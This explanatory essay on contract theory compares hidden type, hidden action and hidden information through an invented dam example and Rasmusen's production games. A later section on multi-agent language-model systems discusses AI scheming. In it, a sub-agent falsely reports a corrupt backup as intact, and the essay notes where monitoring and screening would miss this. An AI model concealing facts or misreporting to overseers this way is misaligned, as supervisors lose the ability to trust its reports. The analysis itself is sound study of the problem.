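# Hidden information about the world as a third asymmetry beside hidden type and hidden action

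## Three things a principal may not know about an agent

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task or a decision, and an agent is the party that carries it out. Patients delegate to physicians, shareholders to managers, and landlords to farmers who work the land for a share of the crop. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, which is often why the principal hired him. If their goals differ, the agent can use this knowledge for his own ends, and the principal may have no easy way to tell. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies what agreement the principal should offer in that situation. AI researchers have run into a similar problem with systems that withhold facts from the people who rely on them.

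An agent may have private information, which is anything he knows and the principal does not. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, says it can concern the agent's type, his actions or the outside world. A hidden type is a lasting feature of the agent, such as his goals or ability, that the principal cannot see. A hidden action is something he does, or fails to do, out of her sight. Hidden information is a fact about the world that matters to her and that only he has observed. Many economists use "hidden information" more broadly, to include what the agent knows about himself, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, counted only two kinds of agency problem. Economists and AI researchers still disagree about whether hidden information is a separate problem or one of the other two under a new name.

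### Who observes what

In this theory, a contract is a rule the parties set in advance that ties the agent's pay to things the principal will later observe. Rasmusen points out that the models assume a court will punish whoever breaks the contract, if public information proves the breach. A clause about something only the agent knows is therefore of little use to the principal.

A small model can represent all three asymmetries. Let *t* be the agent's type, *a* his action, and *s* the state of the world, meaning the facts outside the agent that determine which action is best for the principal. Her payoff is *v*(*a*, *s*), and his is *u*(*a*, *s*, *t*) plus whatever the contract pays him. He knows *t* because it is a fact about himself and *a* because he chooses it, but he knows *s* only if he can observe it. If the principal does not know *t*, she cannot predict what the agent will do. If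 she does not know *a*, she cannot tell what he did, and if she does not know *s*, she cannot tell which action would have been best for her.

Adding hidden information to a model of hidden action seems to require only a small change. In the basic model of *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), the agent's effort and a random state of nature together determine the outcome, and the agent chooses his effort before either party learns anything about the state. Both parties are then equally ignorant of the world, and the principal's only disadvantage is that she cannot see the effort. Towards the end of the paper, Holmstrom lets the agent see a signal *z* about the state before choosing. Instead of a single level of effort *a*, the agent now chooses a plan *a*(*z*), which sets a level for each signal he might see. Holmstrom found that the best contract keeps much the same character.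 But effort is also hidden in the extended model, so the result does not isolate the effect of hidden information.

### A dam and its gauge

An invented example can separate hidden information about the world from hidden type and hidden action. The owner of a dam must decide whether to fill its reservoir or leave it drained. The dam is sound with probability 0.8 and cracked with probability 0.2, and a gauge inside the wall shows which. Filling the reservoir is worth 10 to her if the dam is sound and minus 100 if it is cracked. Leaving it drained is worth 0 either way.

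Without the reading, filling has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so she drains and gets 0. With a truthful reading, she fills when the dam is sound and drains when it is cracked, which gives her an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. She should therefore pay up to 8 for the reading. All of the gain comes from filling sound dams that she would otherwise have left empty.

She employs an operator. In each version of the story he has one advantage over her, and the rest is in the open.

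| Version | Operator's goals (*t*) | Operator's conduct (*a*) | Gauge reading (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden type | Operator only | Both | Both |
| Hidden action | Both | Operator only | Nobody, unless the operator inspects |
| Hidden information | Both | Both | Operator only |

**Hidden type.** Suppose anyone can read the gauge's dial, and the owner can watch the operator work the sluice, but she must hand the sluice over for the season before the reading comes in. Some operators rent out boats and gain 3 whenever the reservoir is full. Others have no stake and follow the dial. She cannot tell which kind she is hiring. An operator without boats brings her 8. One with boats fills the reservoir whatever the dial shows, and brings her −12. If a fraction *q* of operators have boats, hiring one at random is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 12*q*, or 8 − 20*q*, on average, so she should hire only if *q*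 is below 0.4.

By the end of the season she has seen the reading and everything he did. What she didn't know was what kind of man he was, and she was harmed by not knowing it when she hired him. A fine could fix much of this. If a court will make him pay more than 3 for filling against the dial, the boats no longer matter. She needs only an upper limit on what an operator might gain, and an operator with enough money to pay the fine.

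**Hidden action.** Now the owner knows that the operator has no boats and no other stake in the water. The gauge is at the bottom of a shaft, and he counts the climb as a loss of 1. He can stay upstairs and report "sound", which is the more likely answer, but then he knows no more about the dam than she does. If she believes him and fills the reservoir, her expected result is −12 again.

Here the owner can get him to climb and report truthfully by making his pay depend on the outcome. Suppose he receives a bonus *B* when a filled reservoir holds, pays a fine *F* when it bursts, and gets nothing when she drains it. Climbing and reporting truthfully gives him 0.8*B* − 1. Staying upstairs gives him 0.8*B* − 0.2*F* if he reports "sound" and 0 if he reports "cracked". He prefers to climb once *F* exceeds 5 and *B* exceeds 1.25. At those values the bonus costs the owner 1 on average, so she keeps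 7, the full value of the reading minus the cost of the climb.

That result depends on an operator who does not mind risk. Holmstrom assumed an agent who does, and showed that the principal then does worse than if she could see his effort, because the pay that motivates him also exposes him to bad luck. He also showed that any further evidence of effort, such as fresh mud on the ladder, improves the contract if it costs nothing to collect, even if the evidence is noisy.

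**Hidden information.** In the last version, reading the gauge takes no effort, but only the operator can see it. The owner knows everything about him, including his boats, and can watch the sluice. He gains 3 from a full reservoir, so he will report "sound" whatever he sees. She knows this, so she ignores his report and drains the reservoir. She forgoes the full 8 even though she has no doubt about his goals or his conduct.

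The principal's position is more difficult if the operator works the sluice himself and gains 3 when the reservoir is empty, because he can sell gravel from its dry bed. He then drains it every time, and she loses 10 whenever the dam was sound, which is four times in five. She sees what he did, but an honest operator would have done the same with a cracked dam. Draining also leaves the wall untested, whereas filling the reservoir would soon expose a crack.

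Arrow described this situation as one in which the agent "has made some observation that the principal has not made". The principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow added that the agent *should* use the observation. Removing the operator's discretion would stop the abuse, but it would also lose the 8 that made him worth employing. Arrow's example was a planned economy, in which factory managers know what their factories could produce and the planners do not. Managers who admit their full capacity can expect harder targets, so they have reason to keep quiet.

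*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) analyses a scheme that pays an employee his wage if he makes the best decision for the organisation and nothing if he does not. The scheme gives him the right incentive, but the head of the organisation must know what the best decision would have been. Groves thought this requirement unreasonable, especially where the head's information comes from the employees' own messages. Likewise, the owner would already need the reading to judge whether the operator's decisions were right.

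Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. Arrow used the physician as an example of hidden action, since the patient cannot judge how diligent the treatment is, but a physician has also seen test results that the patient could not interpret. It also matters when the agent learns something. Rasmusen describes a worker whose ability the employer cannot see. If the worker knows his ability before he signs the contract, Rasmusen classes the case as adverse selection, the insurance term that economists commonly use for hidden type. If he discovers it only on the job, Rasmusen calls it hidden knowledge. Cases can therefore differ both in what the hidden fact concerns and in when the agent learns it. These two distinctions happen to coincide in the dam example, where the operator has his goals before he is hired and reads the gauge afterward.

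### When the agent shares the principal's goals

This version differs from the last only in what the operator wants. He alone can still see the gauge, but he now cares about the owner's result exactly as she does, and she knows it. He fills the reservoir if the gauge shows a sound dam and drains it if the gauge shows a crack, so she can tell the reading by looking at the water. Not seeing the gauge herself doesn't reduce her result. She gets her 8 without asking him anything or using a fine or a bonus.

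Economists worked out the general form of this case before they had a theory of incentives. In the theory of teams, developed by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, people act on different information in pursuit of one goal, so their only task is to manage the flow of information well. As Groves put it, a team has no incentive problem because it has no conflict of interest. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, concluded that an incentive problem requires both conflicting objectives and information that only some of the parties hold. If the agent has other goals but no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent completely. Pratt and Zeckhauser add that team members cooperate of their own accord, but only within the limits and costs of communication. For example, an operator who reads a dial with a hundred marks but can only open or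 shut a sluice can show the owner only whether the reading was good enough.

Shared goals are also not quite enough. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on teams, defines their members as having common interests and common beliefs. Suppose the operator wants what the owner wants but thinks the gauge gives false alarms. Filling breaks even when the chance of a crack is 1 in 11, since ten chances of gaining 10 balance one chance of losing 100. If he still puts the chance below 1 in 11 after an alarm, he will fill the reservoir in good faith, and she can no longer infer from the full reservoir what the gauge showed.

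In another respect the condition is stricter than it needs to be, because goals that are close but not identical can be enough. Suppose the operator with the boats also receives a share of the owner's result, as in the profit-sharing plans that Groves also examined. When the gauge shows a crack, filling now brings him 3 from the boats and costs him his share of 100, so he prefers to drain if his share is above 3 per cent. At 4 per cent he tells the truth, even though his interests still differ from hers, and she keeps 7.68 of her 8.

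The answer is less clear-cut when the agent observes a quantity that can take any value in a range. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose messages don't directly affect either party's payoff and a receiver who then acts. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval his observation falls in. An operator might admit that the pressure is "high" without giving the figure. The messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences grow more alike, and *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) shows that the sender reveals almost everything as the preferences become arbitrarily close.

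All of this assumes that the owner knows how far the operator's goals match her own. Suppose instead that he either shares them fully or, with probability *q*, has boats and fills the reservoir whether or not the dam is sound. Her uncertainty about his goals then makes her uncertain about the dam. If she finds the reservoir full, the chance that the dam is sound is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*q*). At *q* = 0.4 that is 10 in 11, the point at which filling stops being worth the risk.

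Views differ on how much this hidden information matters. If the owner could establish that the operator wants what she wants, he would tell her the gauge reading unprompted, which suggests that the problem was his goals all along. But she would naturally check whether he shares her goals by comparing what he did with what the gauge showed, and she can't do that because only he has seen the gauge.

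## The view that hidden information is a kind of hidden type

Many economists would treat the reading on the dam's gauge as a kind of hidden type. In their view, a theory of incentives needs only two categories, one for agents who misreport what they know and one for agents who do the wrong thing out of sight. They would say the owner faces the same problem in writing the contract whether the operator is hiding his boats or a crack in the wall, because in both cases she has to give him a reason to tell her.

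Arrow took this view in his 1984 report, which came out as a book chapter the following year. One of his examples of hidden information concerns a fact about the world, the size of an oil field. Companies that bid for an oil lease may first drill test holes and survey the ground, so each comes to the auction with an estimate that neither its rivals nor the government has seen. His other example concerns a fact about a person, the wage a taxpayer is able to earn. Income tax distorts people's choice between work and leisure, and the government could in principle avoid this if it could observe that wage, but only the taxpayer knows it. Arrow compared the two examples directly and treated them as the same kind of private information.

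He thought that the insurance terms "adverse selection" and "moral hazard" fitted only special cases, such as the life-insurance customer who knows he is likely to die young. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, extended them to cover every case. In a 1991 book, as Rasmusen reports, he suggested "moral hazard" for the problem of people taking the wrong action and "adverse selection" for the problem of people misreporting information. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), he explained the split by imagining a trustworthy mediator who hears a confidential report from each person and then recommends an action to each. A person can upset the plan by lying in his report or by disobeying the recommendation. An operator who conceals his boats and an operator who misreports the gauge have both lied to the mediator, so Myerson's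 scheme classes both as adverse selection.

### Harsanyi's types

The view that hidden information is a kind of hidden type rests on a device that Harsanyi introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He wanted to analyse situations in which people are unsure of one another's payoffs, options or knowledge. Such situations are hard to reason about directly because each person has to guess what the others believe, what they believe about his beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced them with a game in which chance first draws a "type" for each player from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only his own type.

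A Harsanyi type contains everything that a player knows and the others do not, so it is much broader than a hidden type. The operator of the dam has one of four Harsanyi types, because he either has boats or does not, and has read either "sound" or "cracked". If 40 per cent of operators have boats, the four types have the following probabilities.

| | Gauge shows "sound" | Gauge shows "cracked" |
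|---|---|---|
| Has boats | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Has no boats and shares the owner's goals | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Only the operator in the bottom right-hand corner drains the reservoir. If the owner finds it full, she is dealing with one of the other three, whose probabilities add up to 0.88. The dam is sound in 0.80 of that 0.88, so the probability that it is sound is 10 in 11, as she worked out before. She reaches this figure without separating her doubts about the operator from her doubts about the dam.

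For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumed that everyone's beliefs come from a common distribution. An operator who distrusts the gauge while the owner trusts it does not fit that assumption. But Harsanyi's device can easily represent an agent who learns something after he is hired. Rasmusen (2003), in *Mechanism Design*, describes agents who are identical when they sign and "develop private types midway through, depending on what they have seen".

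### The revelation principle

For every contract under which the agent lies, there is another that produces the same outcome and gives him no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle, and Myerson and several others found it independently around the end of the 1970s. It means that a principal who expects lies can consider only contracts that give the agent no reason to lie, and doesn't have to search through endless others, each with its own pattern of lying.

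Rasmusen (2006), in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, illustrates this with a tax. Suppose a government charges more tax to people who report higher incomes, but cannot catch someone who earns $70,000 and reports $50,000. People at both income levels will then report $50,000. If the government instead taxed both incomes at the amount it used to charge on $50,000, it would collect exactly as much as before, and the person earning $70,000 could report his income truthfully without paying more tax.

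The general proof follows the same route:

1. Take any contract and any equilibrium of it, meaning that each person is already doing the best he can given what the others do. Some of them may be lying or shirking.
2. Let everyone report his Harsanyi type to a mediator.
3. The mediator works out what each person would have said under the old contract, lies included, and what the old contract would have prescribed in response.
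4. If the old contract also left people free to disobey, the mediator works out what they would actually have done and recommends exactly that.
5. Suppose that someone could now gain by lying to the mediator. He would get the result that the old contract gave to a person of some other type. But he could have had that result under the old contract by imitating that type, so he was not doing the best he could after all, which contradicts the first step.

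The principal can therefore consider only contracts under which the agent does best by reporting honestly. Under such a contract, the taxpayer on $70,000 still keeps everything he used to gain by lying, but he now gets it without having to lie.

Rasmusen notes that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the principal cannot breach the contract. Once the taxpayer has reported earning $70,000, the government knows his income and would like to charge him more. If he expects it to do so, he will go back to reporting $50,000. The factory managers in Arrow's planned economy were in the same position, and the revelation principle does not help a planner who cannot promise to leave their targets alone.

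### One constraint for both kinds of fact

An honest contract has to satisfy a set of incentive constraints. Let *U*(*r*, *θ*) be what the agent gets if he reports *r* when his Harsanyi type is really *θ*. He reports truthfully if

*U*(*θ*, *θ*) ≥ *U*(*r*, *θ*) for every other report *r* that he could make.

*θ* enters this inequality only through what the agent stands to gain, so the inequality has the same form whether *θ* describes the agent or something he has seen.

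An example in Myerson's lecture shows how little it matters what a person's private information is about. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. A seller whose value is $0 expects a profit of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30 if he reports it truthfully. If he claims $80, he sells only to a buyer who values the object at $100, but the price is $90, so he expects $45. He will therefore lie, and the plan fails. Myerson did not explain why the object might be worth $80 to the seller. He might be fond of it, or he might have a private appraisal showing that he could sell it elsewhere for that amount. In both cases, the seller whose value is $0 expects $30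 from honesty and $45 from lying.

### Production Game VII

In Game VII of *Adverse Selection* (Rasmusen 2005), the hidden fact is about the world, whose state is good or bad with equal probability. The agent sees the state before he decides whether to sign the contract, but the principal does not. He then chooses an effort *e* that she cannot observe and that costs him *e*². Output is 3*e* in the good state and *e* in the bad one. She sees the output and pays a wage that depends on it. Both are risk-neutral, and the agent gets 0 if he doesn't sign.

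If the principal could see the state too, she would ask for an output of 4.5 in the good state, which costs the agent 2.25 in effort, and 0.5 in the bad state, which costs him 0.25. She would pay him exactly those costs and make an average profit of 1.25.

Now suppose she offers the same two deals without seeing the state. In the good state, the agent can produce 0.5 with an effort of one sixth, at a cost of about 0.03, and collect a wage of 0.25. The other deal would leave him with no net gain, so he behaves as though the state were bad, and she makes only 0.25 in either state.

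To prevent this, she has to pay him at least as much for the high output as he could gain by pretending. Call the bad-state output *q*. She must pay *q*² for it, since that is what it costs in the bad state. In the good state the same output costs him only *q*²/9, so by pretending he would keep 8*q*²/9. She has to let him have that amount anyway. It is his information rent, the extra payoff he earns because she lacks his private information. The principal's expected payoff is then

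½(2.25 − 8*q*²/9) + ½(*q* − *q*²).

This is highest when 1 − 2*q* = 16*q*/9, which gives *q* = 9/34, or about 0.26. She asks for roughly half the efficient output in the bad state, purely to make it less attractive to pretend the state is bad when it is good.

| | Good state: output and wage | Bad state: output and wage | Agent's rent in the good state | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
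| Principal sees the state | 4.5 for 2.25 | 0.5 for 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| State hidden, efficient output kept | 4.5 for 2.47 | 0.5 for 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| State hidden, best contract | 4.5 for 2.31 | 0.26 for 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.19 |

(Rasmusen prints the good-state wage in the last row as about 2.32, but his own formula gives 2.31. The rent and the principal's payoff follow from the formula.)

The best contract also depends on the principal committing not to renegotiate. If the agent picks the low output before he starts work, the principal learns that the state is bad, and both of them could then gain by raising output to 0.5. But if he expects her to renegotiate, he will pick the low output in the good state too.

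Renaming the states is enough to turn the game into one about hidden type. Suppose that half of all workers are skilled and produce 3*e*, half are unskilled and produce *e*, and each worker knows which he is. Every number in the table stays the same. The constraints on the agent's report are also the same in Rasmusen's Production Game VIII, even though the agent there learns the state only after signing.

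Arrow found the same pattern in a case about people's tastes. A public utility cannot tell keen customers from less keen ones, so it offers two packages and lets them choose. It does best by making the smaller package slightly smaller than the efficient size. A slight cut from that size loses almost nothing on the less keen customers, and it lets the utility charge the keen ones noticeably more, because the smaller package now tempts them less. In Rasmusen's game, cutting the bad-state output from 0.5 to 0.4 costs the principal 0.01 in the bad state and saves her 0.08 in the good one. Arrow called such distortions a very general feature of hidden-knowledge models.

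### When the fact matters only to the principal

The dam differs from Rasmusen's game in one respect. The operator with boats gains 3 from a full reservoir whatever the gauge shows, so the reading doesn't affect his payoff. The owner can still pay him to report truthfully. If she promises him 3 whenever he reports a crack, he gets 3 either way and has no reason to lie. The promise costs her 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and she keeps 7.4 of the 8 that the reading is worth.

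But a small change in the payment breaks the arrangement. At 2.99 he always reports "sound", and at 3.01 he always reports "cracked". A contract that depends on his report alone can at best leave him indifferent, because whichever report pays him more after one reading also pays him more after the other. In Production Game VII, by contrast, the principal can make the agent strictly prefer the high output in the good state by paying a slightly higher wage for it. The agent still would not attempt it in the bad state, where it would cost him more than 20.

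The truth is hard to buy from an agent when the fact doesn't affect his own payoff, and this can be true of facts about the agent as well as facts about the world. A cook who carries a disease that never makes him ill has a hidden type that matters only to his employer and the guests. The size of an oil field, by contrast, is a fact about the world that does affect the bidder's own profit. A defender of the two-category view can therefore grant that the dam is a difficult case and deny that it belongs to a third category.

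### The two-way count in AI research

AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of principal-agent theory along with its division of information asymmetries into hidden type and hidden action. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that when one language model, the supervisor, divides a task among other models and combines their answers, the supervisor is a principal and the sub-agents are its agents. Each sub-agent works within its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The supervisor's window is limited too, so it cannot read everything its sub-agents have read.

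Rauba and colleagues list context windows, latent computation, task-specific results and reasoning traces as examples of a sub-agent's private information. The sub-agent comes across or works out most of these during the task. Yet they define adverse selection as private information that an agent holds "about its type before contracting or delegation", and moral hazard as unobservable action afterwards. A result that a sub-agent obtains halfway through its task fits neither definition, because it is neither a fact about the sub-agent's type nor an action.

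Rauba and colleagues address such cases in their discussion of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its principal does not share. They suggest treating the model's public release as the start of the contract. A model that conceals before release that its goals are misaligned is then a case of adverse selection, and a model that acquires information after release and withholds it is a case of moral hazard. They concede that the distinction is less clear here than in economics, because nobody has settled what a contract with a language model would be. Their solution also conflicts with Myerson's. He classed misreported information as adverse selection, but they class it as moral hazard if the model acquired the information after release.

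Treating the silence as a hidden action leaves out the information being withheld. Suppose a supervisor asks a sub-agent whether a database backup is intact. The sub-agent opens a log, finds that the backup is corrupt, and reports that it is fine. The supervisor may see everything the sub-agent did, including which files it opened and what it reported, and still not know what was in the log. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring or feedback from outcomes to address hidden actions, and stronger screening and evaluation to address misrepresented types. Monitoring would expose this lie only if it covered the contents of the log, and outcomes would expose it only if someone later needed the backup. Screening before release might show that the model was inclined to lie, but it could not reveal the contents of a log that did not yet exist.

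The gap is in the paper's verbal definition, and its mathematics could be read in a way that closes it. In the formal part, each agent has a private type *θ*, which could be a Harsanyi type and so include whatever the sub-agent has read. But "type" would then no longer mean what it means when Rauba and colleagues speak of an aligned or a misaligned type. A sub-agent's type would change every time it opened a file, and a developer who had correctly established its goals before release would know only part of its type.

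## The view that hidden information is a separate problem

Economists who want a third category can give two reasons for it. The argument from timing is that the agent may learn the fact only after he has signed the contract, when it is too late for him to bargain over it. The argument from content is that the fact may change what the principal herself gains or loses, whereas a fact such as the agent's cost of effort matters to her only through what he will accept. The two arguments are easy to confuse because the dam's gauge fits both, but they lead to different conclusions about what the principal can achieve, and only the argument from content applies easily to AI.

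### Signing first and learning later

Rasmusen sorts models of private information by whether the parties sign a contract before or after one of them knows more than the other, and by whether they can see each other's actions. He classifies models in which the agent learns something after signing as "moral hazard with hidden knowledge". In a model of hidden action, the agent chooses his effort, and a random event then affects the result. With hidden knowledge, the random event comes first, and the agent observes it before he acts and sends the principal a message. Rasmusen's examples are a company president who makes investment decisions for the shareholders, and a bank that knows how safe its loans are when the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, does not.

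A single firm can have all three advantages. In Rasmusen's example, a government wants a firm to provide cable television to a city. The firm knows something about its costs before it accepts the franchise, discovers more once it starts operating, and chooses how hard to work to keep them down. Rasmusen classes these as adverse selection, moral hazard with hidden knowledge and moral hazard with hidden actions. The first two both concern facts about the firm's costs and differ only in when the firm learns them.

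The date when the agent learns the hidden information matters because it determines which participation constraints the contract must satisfy. A participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by signing as by refusing. In Holmstrom's model of an agent who sees a signal about the state before choosing his effort, the agent signs before the signal arrives. The contract therefore needs only one participation constraint, on his average payoff over all the signals he might see, and he may do badly after some of them. The incentive constraints apply to each signal separately because he chooses his effort after seeing it. If he saw the signal before signing, the contract would also need a separate participation constraint for each signal.

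In Holmstrom's basic model, neither party knows anything about the state, and the principal would always like the agent to work a little harder than the best contract makes him. His extended model adds a difficulty by giving the agent a private signal, because the principal may then want more effort after some signals and less after others. The same pay schedule has to apply after every signal, and over some range of results it may pay the agent more than an extra dollar for an extra dollar of output.

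In *The Theory of Contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom (1986) classified models mainly by whether the agent has private information before signing the contract. They called the models in which he does adverse selection, and left them almost entirely out of their survey. They called the rest moral hazard and divided it into hidden action and hidden information, using Arrow's terms. Their typical case of hidden action is a worker whose effort nobody can see. For hidden information, it is an expert manager whose investments the owners can see, although they cannot see the circumstances in which he made them.

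They then conceded that hidden action "formally subsumes" hidden information. In the dam example, this is because the operator can choose any of four plans before he reads the gauge, and each plan gives different probabilities to the three results the owner can see.

| Operator's plan | Full reservoir holds | Full reservoir bursts | Reservoir drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the gauge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
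| Always fill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of what the gauge shows | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The owner cannot see which plan the agent has adopted, so she can treat the plan itself as a hidden action and look for a contract that makes him choose to follow the gauge.

Myerson had classed the same operator under adverse selection because the operator misreports what he knows. Economists can therefore put hidden information in either of the other two categories, depending on whether they focus on what the operator says about the gauge or what he does about it. This makes the formal reduction weaker evidence than it first appears. Despite the reduction, Hart and Holmstrom kept hidden information and hidden action separate because they differ in their economic implications and solution techniques.

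### Production Game VIII

Rasmusen's Production Game VIII shows how much the date of signing can matter. It has the same two states, outputs and costs of effort as Game VII, but the agent signs before rather than after he learns the state.

She still has to stop him from pretending that a good state is bad. If the bad-state output is *q*, his payoff must again be at least 8*q*²/9 higher in the good state than in the bad one. In Game VII he would refuse any deal that lost him money in the bad state, so she had to give him the whole difference as rent. In Game VIII only his average payoff has to reach 0, so she can create the same difference by letting him gain 4*q*²/9 in the good state and lose 4*q*²/9 in the bad one, which costs her nothing on average.

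In Game VII she cut the bad-state output to save on rent. Now there is no rent to save, so she asks for the efficient outputs of 4.5 and 0.5. The wages are

- 4.5²/9 + 4 × 0.5²/9 ≈ 2.36 in the good state, and
- 5 × 0.5²/9 ≈ 0.14 in the bad state.

The agent's effort costs him 2.25 in the good state and 0.25 in the bad one, so he gains 0.11 in the good state, loses 0.11 in the bad one, and expects 0. The principal expects ½(4.5 − 2.36) + ½(0.5 − 0.14) = 1.25, the same as if she could see the state herself.

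In his commentary on this result, Rasmusen mistakenly writes that effort in the bad state is below the efficient level, as it was in Game VII. He gives 0.5 as the efficient bad-state output when he sets up the game, and his solution for the best contract also gives 0.5. The comment is true of Game VII, and he probably carried it over from there.

The principal could also get her 1.25 by selling the agent the right to the whole output for that price. He would then choose the efficient effort in each state, and she would not need a report from him. But he would gain 1 in the good state and lose 1 in the bad one, whereas Rasmusen's wages expose him to the smallest gamble that still gives him reason to report truthfully.

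*Mechanism Design in Adverse Selection and in Moral Hazard with Hidden Information* (1993), an early draft from Rasmusen's textbook, gives general reasons to expect efficient outcomes more often with hidden information than with hidden type or hidden action. The parties know the same things when they sign the contract, so neither can use private information to extract more from the other. The information that only one of them later has is also neutral in itself, whereas the agent would rather avoid effort.

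The result depends on the agent accepting a gamble and then honouring it. If he can quit after seeing the state, he will leave in the bad state rather than lose 0.11. With the same wages, the principal then earns something only in the good state, and her average payoff falls to ½ × 2.14 = 1.07. To keep him, she has to cover his costs in the bad state, which restores the separate participation constraint that lowered her payoff in Game VII. Her best contract is then the one from Game VII, which gives her 1.19.

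A limit on what the agent can lose has a similar effect, as David Sappington showed in 1983 for a risk-neutral agent who signs before he learns the state. In Rasmusen's game, the damage depends on how much the agent can lose. If he can lose at most 0.05, the principal can create a difference of 0.10 between his payoffs in the two states without giving him any rent. That is enough to keep him honest if 8*q*²/9 is no more than 0.10, so the bad-state output can be about 0.34. A higher output would require a rent that costs her more than the extra output is worth.

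| When the agent learns the state | Bad-state output | Agent's payoff in the good and bad states | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing (Game VII) | 0.26 | 0.06 and 0 | 1.19 |
| After signing, and he must stay (Game VIII) | 0.5 | 0.11 and −0.11 | 1.25 |
| After signing, and he can lose at most 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 1.24 |
| After signing, and he can quit | 0.26 | 0.06 and 0 | 1.19 |

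The kind of loss the agent cannot bear also matters. Rasmusen's contract pays him a positive wage of 0.14 even in the bad state, and he comes out behind only because his effort cost of 0.25 exceeds that wage. An agent with no money can still sign if that cost is only fatigue, but he may be unable to if it is money he must spend on materials. A risk-averse agent could also sign, but he would want extra pay for the risk, so the principal would no longer get the full 1.25.

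### Facts that change the principal's own payoff

In the production games, the principal's payoff is the output minus the wage. Once she has received 4.5 and paid 2.36, she is equally well off whether the state was good or bad, so the state matters to her only because it changes how much effort the agent needs. Economists call this private values. Under common values, the hidden fact directly affects the uninformed party's payoff. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole based their work on principals with private information on this distinction, which applies equally to agents with private information. The dam is a case of common values, since a full reservoir benefits the owner only if the wall is sound.

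A fact about the world can fall on either side of this line. In the Salesman Game of *Mechanism Design in Adverse Selection and in Moral Hazard with Hidden Information*, a salesman signs a contract and then discovers whether his customer is a "Pushover" or a "Bonanza", which determines how hard he must work to sell a given amount. The manager's profit is sales minus the wage, so this is a case of private values. The paper also describes how IBM's subsidiary in Brazil dealt with this problem. It assigned each salesman a quota, asked him to forecast his sales as a percentage of it, and used the forecast to set how his pay would rise with his sales. A salesman who forecast high sales earned more if he achieved them and less if he did not. In the model's terms, the company wanted to know about the customers only to get the right amount of effort from the salesmen.

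The date of signing makes no difference in the dam example, although it determines whether the principal gets 1.25 or 1.19 in the production games. Suppose the operator's pay depends only on his report and the position of the sluice. He gains 3 from a full reservoir whether the wall is sound or cracked, so any such contract is worth the same to him before and after he reads the gauge. Reading it before signing would therefore not help him bargain, and the owner would save no rent by having him sign first. Either way, she could lose the 8 that the reading is worth.

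Timing and content therefore divide the cases differently, as some of Rasmusen's examples and the dam show.

| | Agent learns the fact before signing | Agent learns the fact after signing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact changes only the agent's costs** | State in Game VII | State in Game VIII; the salesman's customer |
| **Fact changes the principal's payoff directly** | Insurance customer's HIV infection | Safety of a bank's loans; the dam's gauge |

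The infection is a problem for basing the third category on common values alone because, like the cook's disease, it matters to the principal but is a fact about the agent. The gauge differs because the owner cannot learn its reading by examining the operator's lasting features. A blood test would reveal the infection to an insurer, but no test of the operator's character or skill would reveal a crack in the wall. The argument from content therefore requires that the fact both matter directly to the principal and lie outside the agent.

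The owner can escape the difficulty by selling the dam, as the principal could in Game VIII, if the whole loss from a burst passes to the buyer. If the operator with boats bought it, he would gain 13 by filling it when sound and lose 97 by filling it when cracked, so he would follow the gauge. Before reading the gauge, he would pay up to 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 for the dam, which is more than the reading alone was worth to the owner. Selling fails if a burst would flood her own house and he could not compensate her. Hart and Holmstrom allow for such cases by using separate symbols for the principal's payoff and the outcome a court can verify. The verifiable outcome need not include her payoff, and she can tie his pay only to what it includes.

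### Non-verifiability as a rival for third place

Laffont and Martimort also count three information problems, but their third, after adverse selection and moral hazard, is non-verifiability. Here the principal and the agent end up with the same information, but no court or other third party can observe it. They define adverse selection as private information about the agent's "cost or valuation". The reading on the dam's gauge is neither a cost nor a valuation, and only one of the parties has it, so it has no obvious place in their scheme.

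Suppose the owner installs a second dial in her own house and sees the operator drain a sound dam. She knows that he acted against her interests. But if the dials keep no record, she cannot prove it, and a court will not enforce a fine that depends on the reading. The problem in this case is non-verifiability. Without the second dial, she faces hidden information, so she does not know whether there is anything to prove.

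Information that both parties have is easier to use in a contract than private information, even if neither can prove it. Rasmusen illustrates this by applying a scheme of Maskin's to the production game. The principal and the agent each tell a court, separately and at the same time, whether the state is good or bad. If they disagree, both get nothing. If they agree, the court enforces the efficient deal, which is an output of 4.5 for a wage of 2.25 in the good state and an output of 0.5 for a wage of 0.25 in the bad state. As long as the principal reports truthfully, the agent cannot gain by contradicting her, and her average profit is 1.25.

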